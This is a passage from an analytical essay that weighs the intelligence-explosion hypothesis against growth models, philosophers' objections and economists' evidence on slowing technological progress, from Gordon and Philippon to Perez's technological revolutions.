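A is the level of the technology, L the research effort that goes into it, and c a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research can run in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

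growth rate = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

When β is 0.3, each doubling of the technology cuts the growth a given team can achieve by about 19 per cent. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows for any β above zero.

The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If research effort doubles once and stays at the new level, growth jumps, then fades as ideas get harder to find. By the time growth is back to its old rate, the technology has doubled r times. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate instead, the technology eventually doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

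Now let machines do the research. If A measures the efficiency of AI software, doubling it halves the computing that each machine researcher needs, so the same stock of chips can run twice as many. Research effort then grows in proportion to A. Writing kA for L, with k another constant, gives

dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The first equation is the growth law described earlier, with φ equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If λ is less than β, growth slows forever, even with machines doing all the work. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

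With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2 and each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a period 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times as long as the first doubling. With the two values swapped, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. The table gives the time elapsed, counting the first doubling as 1.

| Doublings | Level of A | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
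|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.81 | 2 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.44 | 5 | 7.91 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4.66 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 5.24 | 20 | 273 |
| no limit | infinite | 5.33 | never | never |

If the first doubling took a year, the technology would improve a thousandfold in under five years with r = 2 and in thirty years with r = 0.5. Kendiukhov's model, in which growth becomes hyperbolic once machines replace the engineers, is the special case λ = 1 and β = 0, where ideas never get harder to find.

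The model also includes time, which the proportionality thesis leaves out. Suppose every system has the same amount of time to design its successor. If r is below 1, each successor exceeds its maker by a smaller percentage than the one before, and the thesis is false. If r equals 1, the percentage stays the same, and if r is above 1, it grows, so the thesis is true in both cases. The thesis seemed untestable, but the model reduces it to a comparison of two numbers that people can try to estimate from the history of research.

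The weak point is the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to A, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Gains in efficiency let the same chips do more of the work that machines can already do, and gains in capability widen the range of research tasks that machines can do. In his model each has its own rate of return, and progress accelerates without limit only if both returns are above 1. With gains in efficiency alone, the tasks that only people can do limit progress even as the number of machine researchers grows, and with gains in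 capability alone, a fixed supply of computing is spread over more and more tasks.

Estimates of whether AI research meets such conditions are still rough. Tadepalli gets an explosion in 49 per cent of his simulations, while Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also warn that λ and β may change over time, so acceleration at one time does not guarantee acceleration later.

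### Gains that shrink

Chalmers thought the most promising way to resist his argument was to deny proportionality. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains would continue indefinitely, but the machines would never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the designers who started the series.

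Walsh made this one of his main objections. If each improvement is half the size of the last, he writes, a system can improve itself infinitely often without ever exceeding twice its original intelligence. That limit assumes the first improvement is half the starting level, and a smaller first improvement gives a lower limit. Walsh is disputing the amplification premise, which would be false if real machines improved this way. He does not doubt that machines will overtake people, and in 2016 he expected it within thirty or forty years.

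His evidence that they might is that AI methods have tended to improve quickly at first and then get stuck. But people made those improvements, and they did not become better designers each time the machines improved. The evidence supports a β above zero, but it is little help in estimating λ or how much research effort the machines themselves will add.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that many diminishing series still grow without limit. In the well-known harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, every term is smaller than the last, yet the total eventually exceeds any number. This is correct, and it shows that diminishing gains do not by themselves imply a ceiling. But the harmonic series grows very slowly. A machine that gained a half of its original intelligence, then a third, then a quarter would need more than 12,000 generations to reach ten times its starting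 level and about 10⁴³ to reach a hundred times. It would not reach AI++ within decades unless the generations became shorter extremely quickly.

Neither series settles much, because each is a possible pattern of gains that its author does not derive from the way research works. The growth model helps a defender of the hypothesis more than the harmonic series does, because growth accelerates in the first worked case even though ideas get harder to find.

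### Being clever and designing cleverness

Walsh rates among the strongest objections the argument that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A program that learns to recognise speech does not thereby learn to invent better learning algorithms. People also learn new skills far more easily than they learn to learn better, and IQ, without the usual rescaling, has risen only slowly over a century.

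This bears on the extension premise as well as on amplification, since Chalmers thought it likely that people would soon be able to improve whatever learning algorithm produced AI. Walsh answered that progress in learning algorithms had been neither quick nor easy, and that deep learning had done nothing to improve itself. His point about deep learning is now out of date, since AI companies report that their systems speed up their own research, as Tadepalli notes, though this is still far from a machine that designs its successor unaided.

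Yampolskiy calls this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion, and his reply rests largely on a definition. A superintelligent system is better than people in every domain, and AI research is a domain, so the system is better at AI research. Good's argument contains the same step. A machine that was brilliant at everything except designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent. But the definition guarantees only that the machine is better than people, while proportionality concerns how much better. A machine ten times as intelligent as its makers could be only slightly better than they are at AI research and still fit the definition. Defenders of the intelligence explosion therefore still have to prove proportionality, though Walsh has not disproved it.

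### A ceiling on intelligence

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter agrees with most of Chalmers's analysis but asks what it could mean for intelligence to explode. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses a measure that gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. An agent's score is its expected success at achieving goals, averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, though real agents could come closer and closer to it. Taken at face value, this maximum makes an explosion impossible.

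He uses games as examples. In noughts and crosses, a player can learn a perfect strategy, after which more intelligence or speed can't improve the results. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching to the end of every game would take more computing than anyone could assemble. Chess programs can therefore keep improving, by smaller and smaller amounts, without ever reaching perfect play.

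A change of scale can turn such a ceiling into an infinity. Suppose a chess program's score at time t is t, so that it approaches the maximum of 1 as t approaches 1. If the program's intelligence is measured by 1/(1 − score) instead, it becomes infinite at t = 1, although the program plays the same chess. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but he adds that near the top a tiny advantage in score might still decide which of two agents wins, as a split second decides a race.

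Like other limits on growth, this ceiling matters only if it is close. It would refute the amplification premise if it left no room for minds as far above people as people are above mice. Hutter doubts that people are so near the top but cannot rule it out. He knows of no good argument that humans are near the limit of what biology allows, let alone what machines could reach. Yampolskiy also accepts that there are limits but thinks they may be too distant to matter in practice. Hutter's theory therefore rules out infinite intelligence but does little to weaken the case for an enormous increase.

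Hutter's stronger objection concerns a society of intelligent programs running on a fixed amount of computing. An explosion there seems implausible to him, even if the programs improve their own algorithms. The growth model assumes this same situation, with a fixed stock of chips and better software supplying all the extra researchers. But Hutter gives no calculation to support his judgement, and an estimate of r above 1 is a reason to disagree with him.

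### Who has to prove what

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough attack on the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, so he does not dispute the equivalence premise. He denies that anyone has given good reason to expect accelerating growth through many later rounds of self-improvement.

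Chalmers defends proportionality only briefly. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities would probably bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent, and he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference in their ability as designers was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show what happens many generations later. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. Both criticisms are right, and Turing's computers also designed nothing themselves. The criticisms remove most of the support that Chalmers gave the proportionality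 thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a more explicit model, in which a machine's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the design effort applied to it ("optimisation power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom supposes that the machine's own contribution to the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows roughly exponentially. To get an explosion, he also assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

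Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall because computing power had been doubling about every eighteen months under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort had not been constant, since chip research needed about eighteen times as much of it in 2014 as in 1971, and that computing power is a poor measure of intelligence. Bostrom's assumption amounts to setting β at zero in the growth model. Thorstad refutes the evidence for that value, and so also the argument from it that growth reaches infinity in 18 months. But growth can still accelerate with β above zero, as long as β is less than λ.

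Thorstad's more general argument from the rising difficulty of research has the same problem. He compares research to fishing a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and says new anglers will not remove the difficulty because it lies in the pond. This describes β well. In the first worked case, research does get harder, as he says. After ten doublings, each machine researcher adds only 1/128 as much to the growth rate as at the start, but there are 1,024 times as many of them, so growth is eight times faster. For his argument to work, Thorstad would have to show that the difficulty of research rises faster than the number of researchers.

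Bottlenecks are a more serious difficulty. If machines can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This undermines the assumption that research effort keeps pace with A, and the defender has to reply that the remaining tenth will shrink to a hundredth and then a thousandth as capability improves. Thorstad's points that hardware has physical limits and that linear gains in performance have required exponential increases in computing also bear on how far the machines can improve and how many resources that would take.

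Thorstad also argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. This is reasonable when the claim is that intelligence will rise by many orders of magnitude at an ever-increasing rate, since few things have ever grown like that for long. The argument is weaker against the bare claim that r is above 1, which is a statement about two exponents and hardly extraordinary in itself. He says his reasons do not rule out an intelligence explosion but place the burden of proof on people who expect one.

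Chalmers's argument, however, requires less growth than the explosion Thorstad doubts. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he regards such exponential growth as often too slow to count as an explosion. But the amplification premise only requires growth "within decades", and twenty years meets that requirement. Even r = 0.5 could be enough. If the first doubling took a year and growth then slowed as in the table, intelligence would still rise a hundredfold in about thirteen years. If the first doubling took ten years, the same gain would take well over a century. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out a runaway, but Chalmers's conclusion also depends on how fast machines are improving when they take over the research.

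## The case that technological progress is slowing

Some sceptics think technology changed everyday life fastest between about 1870 and 1970, and that progress has slowed since then despite the computer. If they are right, the claim that progress is accelerating has been false for half a century, and an intelligence explosion would reverse the recent trend.

### Gordon's special century

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the fullest case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), a history of American living standards since the Civil War. In 1870 no home had electricity and very few had running water. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) cites an 1880s survey which found that the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. By 1970 nearly all Americans had electric light and plumbing, and life expectancy at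 birth had risen from 45 years to 72. Gordon attributes these improvements to inventions from the late nineteenth century, above all electric power and the internal combustion engine.

Gordon acknowledges that computers improved enormously after 1970. But he argues that most progress since then has been in entertainment, communication and the handling of information, while food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions improved more slowly than before. In *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calls the growth of this period "simultaneously dazzling and disappointing".

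American output per hour grew by 1.50 per cent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82 per cent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Better education and extra capital contributed about the same in all three periods, so Gordon attributes the faster growth of the middle one to total factor productivity. The book gives these rates for it:

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, per cent a year |
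|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 |

At these rates, the economy became about 2.5 times as efficient in the fifty years to 1970 and only 1.3 times as efficient in the next 44. Even during the computer boom around 2000, efficiency grew at little more than half the mid-century rate. According to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), output per hour grew through the 2010s at roughly half its pace during the boom.

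The great inventions took decades to raise productivity, but Gordon (2016) thinks computers have already had enough time to do so. In *Off Its Pinnacle*, he argues that most industries had replaced paper with screens by 2005 and that office work changed little over the next decade. This description of the office is out of date now that language models draft documents and write software, but new tools don't by themselves prove that output per hour is growing faster.

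### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon's most original argument is that many of the changes before 1970 brought enormous benefits but cannot happen again. Passengers and freight moved no faster than horses and sailing ships until about 1830. Speeds then rose until the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, and airliners now fly slightly slower to save fuel. Central heating and air conditioning kept homes at a comfortable temperature all year. Running water replaced the bucket, engines replaced the horse, and most of the population moved to cities.

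Some of these are limited by human needs rather than technology. Infant mortality in America fell from 22 per cent in 1890 to less than 1 per cent after 1950, so no discovery could lower it by another 21 points. Even a superhuman engineer could not make a comfortable room much more comfortable. This part of Gordon's argument therefore applies to machine researchers as much as to human ones. Travel speed is a weaker example. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of other airliners from 1976 to 2003, and it failed commercially because it was expensive and noisy, problems that better technology might fix.

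The list also covers only needs that earlier inventions met. People still die of cancer and old age, and most still have to work for a living. The Roots of Progress' review of *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* criticizes Gordon for considering only four groups of future technologies and judging them by how well they worked at the time. For example, he dismissed driverless vehicles partly because they were not yet reliable, but they have since carried paying passengers in several American cities. Almost every invention the book describes went through a stage of working poorly.

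Gordon has no theory that would rule out another cluster of great inventions. He denies that American institutions produced the first one, and says that inventors responded spontaneously to the opportunities of the time. If so, nobody can predict when such opportunities will come again. He has good evidence that progress slowed, but he is extrapolating when he expects it to stay slow, as Kurzweil is when he expects it to speed up.

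### The headwinds

For the book's forecast of growth from 2015 to 2040, Gordon starts from 1.38 per cent a year, the average growth in output per hour since 1970, excluding the boom decade. Slower progress in education reduces this to 1.20 per cent. As the large post-war generation retires, people work fewer hours on average, so output per person grows by only 0.80 per cent. Rising inequality takes 0.40 percentage points off the growth of the typical person's income, and the cost of containing government debt takes off another 0.10. That leaves median disposable income growing by 0.30 per cent a year, compared with 1.69 per cent from 1920 to 2014.

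Gordon calls these drags "headwinds", and in 2012 he listed six, including globalisation and the costs of energy and environmental policy. They matter to American households, but most have little to do with technology. Inequality, for example, can hold down the median income even while laboratories make discoveries faster than ever. His forecast of 1.20 per cent annual growth in output per hour is the relevant one for the singularity hypothesis. At that rate, output per hour would rise by about 35 per cent in 25 years. Gordon expects innovation to continue at its recent pace. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, Gordon (2018) denies that people have already invented everything useful, and finds that patents have increased while productivity growth has fallen.

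Gordon's 2012 paper also makes a bolder projection, which he calls a fantasy. American income per head took 28 years to double from 1929 and another 31 years to double from 1957. In the projection, the next doubling after 2007 takes about a century, because growth falls to 0.2 per cent a year by 2100, its rate in medieval England. These doubling times lengthen again after a single peak in growth, whereas Kurzweil's shrink towards zero. The projection is a useful reminder that growth could rise and fall as one episode, but Gordon chose the 0.2 per cent endpoint rather than deriving it.

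### Free goods and missing output

One objection is that economic statistics miss much of what computers provide, because services such as Wikipedia and search engines are free to use. Gordon agrees, but replies that the statistics missed even more in the past. Radio programmes were free too, and the price of penicillin did not reflect the value of the lives it saved. He also cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who calculated that including the value of falling mortality would triple the growth of output per person between 1900 and 1950.

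The slowdown is also very large compared with any plausible estimate of the unmeasured benefits of free digital goods. If output per hour had kept growing at 2.82 per cent after 1970, it would have been about two thirds higher in 2014. American output that year was roughly $17.5 trillion, so free digital goods would need to be worth nearly $12 trillion a year, or about $37,000 for every American, to make up the difference. They may well account for a small part of it.

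### Low-hanging fruit

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had reached a similar conclusion in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that America had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, the great inventions, and large numbers of clever children who had never been to school. He argued that most of it was gone by the 1970s. Median family income more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose by only 22 per cent in the next 31 years.

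Median income is a poor measure of technology, though, because it also depends on how a country divides its output. Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013) argues more broadly that the pessimists mistake failures of distribution and economic management for failures of innovation. Gordon's figures for total factor productivity avoid this problem, so they strengthen Cowen's case.

Cowen always expected the stagnation to end, but he does not expect AI to end it dramatically. In a January interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he forecast that AI would add half a percentage point to annual American growth. He expected about half of the economy, including government, universities and health care, to change slowly.

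The economic historian Joel Mokyr has the best answer to the claim that the easy discoveries are gone. In an article published alongside Gordon's in 2018, and in earlier essays, he argues that science gives people better tools for making the harder ones. In the seventeenth century the barometer helped to show that air has weight, and the first steam engines worked by atmospheric pressure. Microscopes later made the germ theory of disease possible. Today's scientists have gene sequencers, powerful lasers and computers that can search huge amounts of data. Recent progress in biology fits his argument. By 2022, experimenters had worked out the structures of roughly 190,000 proteins, and an AI system, AlphaFold, had predicted about 200 million.

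Mokyr gives a good reason why discovery need not keep getting harder, which is that better scientific instruments can make it easier. But instruments, especially computers, improved throughout the years after 1970, and productivity growth still fell. Better instruments have not yet been enough to prevent a slowdown, at least as far as productivity figures can show.

### What a grandmother saw

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann makes the same case from family history, writing that he has seen less technological progress than his parents did, and much less than his grandparents. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, antibiotics and the first computers. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could list the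 spread of computing, the contraceptive pill and a moon landing that led to little.

Readers replied with long lists of inventions Nordmann had left out, from pacemakers and medical scanners to satellite navigation and container shipping. One reader had agreed with Nordmann at first but changed his mind while writing his list. The longer lists do not refute Nordmann, whose claim was about the importance of inventions and not their number, but they show how easily people overlook inventions they grew up with. Nordmann's figure for child mortality is better evidence than his list or the readers' lists.

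Nordmann also warned against extrapolating small successes. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Enthusiasts expected the rate to match speech by 2020. Nordmann thought this absurd, because sending each letter took so much concentration. Their prediction was wrong, but Nordmann was also too pessimistic. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation.

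The Australian economist John Quiggin described the same contrast in *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012), his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. His copy took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. In that time he could have downloaded whole shelves of books, each in minutes. Haircuts and restaurant meals took as long as they had a century before, and Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier.

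Kurzweil's supporters can answer that slow cars will not matter once people can send their minds as data or assemble goods atom by atom at home. Quiggin observes that this answer relies on the inventions whose arrival is in question. He allows, however, that computing may take over more and more of the economy, and that those parts may then begin to improve as fast as computers do, as communications did after 1990.

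### Counting inventions and citations

Productivity is an indirect measure of invention, so some researchers have tried to count inventions directly. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, took about 7,200 important events from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he found that the rate had peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. Like Modis, he fitted a curve with a ceiling, and estimated that technology had already reached 85 per cent of its limit.

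Most of the decline in Huebner's figures comes from dividing by population. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person means about 45 innovations a year in 2005, compared with four in 1600. In Kremer's model, progress depends on the total number of inventions, not the number per person. Huebner's figures may show that each person now contributes less to progress than in 1873, but they do not show that progress is slower.

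Kurzweil objected that the list of events was arbitrary. The futurist John Smart added that much innovation now takes place inside complicated machines, where historians do not notice it. A book also has limited space, and if its editor gives each decade a similar number of entries, the rate per head will fall whenever population is growing. Huebner expected the rate to drop to its Dark Ages level by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the arrival of gene editing, mRNA vaccines and language models.

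Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk avoided an editor's choices by using citations. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023) covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A disruptive paper, in their sense, makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the sources it was built on. Over the five years after publication they calculate

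CD = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n₁ is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, n₂ the number that cite both, and n₃ the number that cite only the sources. If these numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Between 1945 and 2010 the average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patents showed a similar decline from 1980.

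Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) then found a flaw in the data. If a database has no record of a paper's sources, n₂ and n₃ must both be zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are more common among older papers. In *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, they report that most of the decline disappears when these papers are excluded. Alexander Petersen and colleagues identified another bias. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, making it more likely that a later author will cite both a paper and one of its sources, even if science has not changed.

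Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they leave out papers with no recorded sources. They may be right about the direction, but the reported fall of more than 90 per cent was very probably exaggerated. Their original study also found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed about the same each year, while the number of ordinary ones had grown. The average can therefore fall while the supply of breakthroughs stays steady. A steady supply is compatible with a singularity, but not with breakthroughs already accelerating.

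### Growth by constant amounts

The economist Thomas Philippon questions the exponential curve itself. Standard growth theory assumes that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant percentage each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it rises by a constant amount:

A(t) = A₀ + bt

growth rate = b / A

The growth rate of productivity falls as its level rises, even though invention has not slowed. Philippon finds that American productivity, set at 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.0245 a year ever since. That was 2.45 per cent at first, but it is less than 1 per cent now that the level is much higher.

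To compare the two theories, he fits each to the years 1947 to 1983 and uses it to predict later years. In the first 36 years, productivity on his straight line rose from 1 to 1.88. The exponential column below repeats that 88 percent gain every 36 years, while the additive column adds 0.88 each time.

| Year | Additive | Its growth rate, per cent | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 2.45 | 1.00 |
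| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.30 | 1.88 |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 0.89 | 3.54 |
| 2055 | 3.65 | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| 2091 | 4.53 | 0.54 | 12.55 |

Actual productivity in 2019 was close to the additive forecast. An exponential extrapolation was already more than a quarter too high, and by 2091 it would be nearly three times too high. Living standards rise more than the table suggests, because more productive economies also accumulate more capital. In Philippon's model, output per hour rises by increasing amounts but at a declining percentage rate.

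Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the idea more formally on American data from 1890 to 2022. They let the trend in both the additive and exponential models change over time and scored each model's forecasts ten years ahead. The evidence was inconclusive until about 1960, then turned increasingly against the exponential model. By 2022, even someone who had strongly favoured that model at the start should have abandoned it. But the test compares only these two models, and they acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. Philippon had originally reported that the additive model outperformed the exponential one in all 23 countries he examined. In the abstract of a 2026 working paper, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe the international figures as consistent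 with it.

Philippon concludes that there was no American slowdown, but his conclusion depends partly on how he treats education. His main series counts the effect of a better-educated workforce as productivity. In a series that removes this effect, the yearly gains shrink somewhat in later years. Gordon also removes it, and his growth rates imply a clear slowdown even in absolute terms. With productivity in 1920 set at 1, they give yearly gains of about 0.031 up to 1970 and 0.019 after that.

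The straight line also has breaks. Philippon uses British data going back to 1600 and finds that the yearly gain increased in the late seventeenth century, around 1830 and around 1930. He connects the last two increases with industrialisation and electricity. Growth has therefore accelerated over the centuries, but in a few jumps, much as in Hanson's reading of the record. Neither model could have predicted the jump of the 1930s, when the estimated yearly gain in America rose by a factor of about three and a half. A jump of that size today would lift productivity growth from a little under 1 per cent a year to about 3 per cent, which is faster than in Gordon's best half-century but far short of a singularity.

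All this evidence comes from a period when people did the research, and defenders of the explosion claim reply that it does not apply to machines. Machine researchers would indeed change the result. In the growth model of the previous section, constant yearly gains from a fixed research effort require β = 1. If the number of machine researchers then rises in proportion to A, the yearly gains grow too, but the percentage growth rate still falls unless λ is at least 1. Research effort has grown enormously since 1930, which puts β above 1 and makes acceleration less likely. Additive growth in the whole economy therefore counts against a runaway in the whole economy, even with machines as the inventors. It is much weaker evidence about AI software, which may have a very different β from transport or health care.

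Some economists who doubt forecasts of rapid growth accept that artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match people across most kinds of mental work, would change the outlook. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, told Fortune (2026) that huge productivity gains from automation would require something close to it. He doubts that such machines are near, so his productivity forecast depends on a forecast about AI.

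## The view that information technology is a late stage of the industrial revolution

Some sceptics accept that technology is still advancing quickly but deny that computers have begun anything fundamentally new. They argue that the great break in human history came with steam power and factories, and that computing and AI are later stages of that industrial revolution. Gordon partly agrees, since he counts computing as the third industrial revolution.

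### A singularity in the nineteenth century

The statistician Cosma Shalizi stated the boldest version of this view in a 2010 blog post, calling it a "semi-crank pet notion". He wrote that the singularity has already happened, that historians call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He lists six things that people expect of a singularity and says all six have already occurred. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) endorses the idea and reproduces the post in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*.

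He begins with exponential growth in technology that makes long-range forecasting impossible, even for geniuses. He names no such genius, but the economist William Stanley Jevons would qualify. In 1865 Jevons warned that more expensive coal would end Britain's industrial lead, and he dismissed petroleum as a replacement. A future singularity would also have this feature, which combines the acceleration claim with the horizon claim.

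It would also share the second item, a disorienting change in how people live, think and organise themselves, and in their natural surroundings. DeLong gives the best evidence that this has happened once. Before 1800, he writes, an economy changed little over a century, and a historian needed perhaps 500 years to see economic change clearly. For most of history, most people farmed, spun, dug and built by hand, but in the richest places only a small and shrinking minority still do.

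The third item is the removal of the old limits of space and time. Railways and the telegraph did this so thoroughly that no later invention can fully repeat it. By the late 1860s a telegram could cross the Atlantic in minutes, and nothing can send a message faster than light. Gordon's argument that some improvements can happen only once applies here.

Shalizi's fourth item, the fusion of people and machines, fits the nineteenth century least well, and he gives no example of it. A mill worker had to keep pace with the loom, but Vinge wrote of linking human minds with computers, which is a much closer connection.

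In his last two items, Shalizi says that the nineteenth century created vast, impersonal systems for processing information, namely markets and bureaucracies, and that these drew more and more of the world into their operations. He concedes that they are not intelligent in the way people are. A future singularity would involve intelligent systems, but they would not need to expand. A machine could in principle redesign itself many times inside one laboratory.

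All six items describe the effects of a singularity on the world, not Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. Nineteenth-century machine tools made parts for other machine tools, but people designed them. Shalizi makes a reasonable case that something like the acceleration claim has already come true once, but he does not address the explosion claim.

It is also doubtful that the change was abrupt. DeLong divides it into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, and considers it half finished. When he wrote, only 5 per cent of people lived in countries with an average income above $40,000 a year, and at least a quarter still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had. He expects their development to take much of this century and the next. The whole transformation would then take about four centuries, which is abrupt only compared with the ten thousand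 years of farming before it.

DeLong suspects that people may never again see such a deep change happen so quickly. But the precedent also weakens the sceptics' case, because a second break of this size is easier to believe in if one has already happened and hardly anyone saw it coming. Hanson's sequence of growth modes supports the same conclusion.

### Information work before the computer

The sociologist James Beniger argued for continuity in more detail in *The Control Revolution* (1986). Shalizi used to believe that computers had created a new kind of economy, and he credits Beniger's book with making him doubt this. He summarises the book in *The Information Society and the Information Economy* (1997).

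Beniger mainly argues that an industrial economy cannot run without a great deal of information processing. Steam power moved goods too fast and in too large quantities for people to track informally. Railways needed timetables and clerks, which carriages and caravans could do without. Firms responded mostly with new procedures, such as printed forms, standard parts, systematic records and professional management.

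The share of American workers who handled information rose from 6.5 per cent in 1880 to 24.5 per cent in 1930, when industrial workers made up 35 per cent. All of this growth came before the electronic computer, and IBM was a huge company before it made any computers. When computers arrived, they replaced adding machines, punch-card tabulators, typewriters and human calculators. Shalizi thinks they spread quickly partly because the work already existed.

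Shalizi concludes that the economy is not in any real sense "post-industrial", the sociologist Daniel Bell's term for a society organised around services and theoretical knowledge. He cites the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who preferred "hyper-industrial" because mechanisation and the division of labour were spreading into services as they had spread through factories. DeLong, however, accepts "post-industrial" as a description of the present pattern. Shalizi and DeLong agree that the great break came in the nineteenth century but disagree about whether another era has begun.

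Beniger's figures are good evidence of where computing came from but weaker evidence of where it is going, because a technology can outgrow the need that produced it. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines, and anyone in 1750 could have shown, correctly, that steam met an existing need in an old industry. Shalizi allows that computers may have caused the upheavals of recent decades, much as electrification disturbed every industry in its day.

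If computers only kept track of goods and money, their benefits would fade once firms had both under good control. This argument is harder to apply to a machine that does scientific research.

### Perez's five surges

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British scholar of innovation, has applied the idea of continuity to modern AI in the most detail. Her work began in Venezuela in the mid-1970s, when her task was to find structural causes for the jump in oil prices. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), she recalls finding that everything in modern life used oil or electricity or contained petrochemicals. She wondered what would happen now that oil was expensive, and decided that cheap microelectronics would replace oil as the driver of innovation.

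In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) repeats the definition of a technological revolution from her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. It is a cluster of closely connected new technologies and industries that can transform the whole economy and drive a long period of growth. It generally includes a cheap input that every industry uses, such as a fuel or a material. It also brings new products, processes and infrastructure, and the infrastructure usually makes transport or communication faster and much cheaper. Perez distinguishes a technological revolution from a revolutionary technology because no single invention, however powerful, meets this definition.

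She counts five revolutions. Ben Thompson, in *The Death and Birth of Technological Revolutions* (2021), an essay for his newsletter Stratechery, lists the event from which she dates each one:

| Revolution | Starting event | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1771, Arkwright's mill opens at Cromford | 58 |
| Steam and railways | 1829, test of the *Rocket* locomotive | 46 |
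| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | 33 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, first Ford Model T | 63 |
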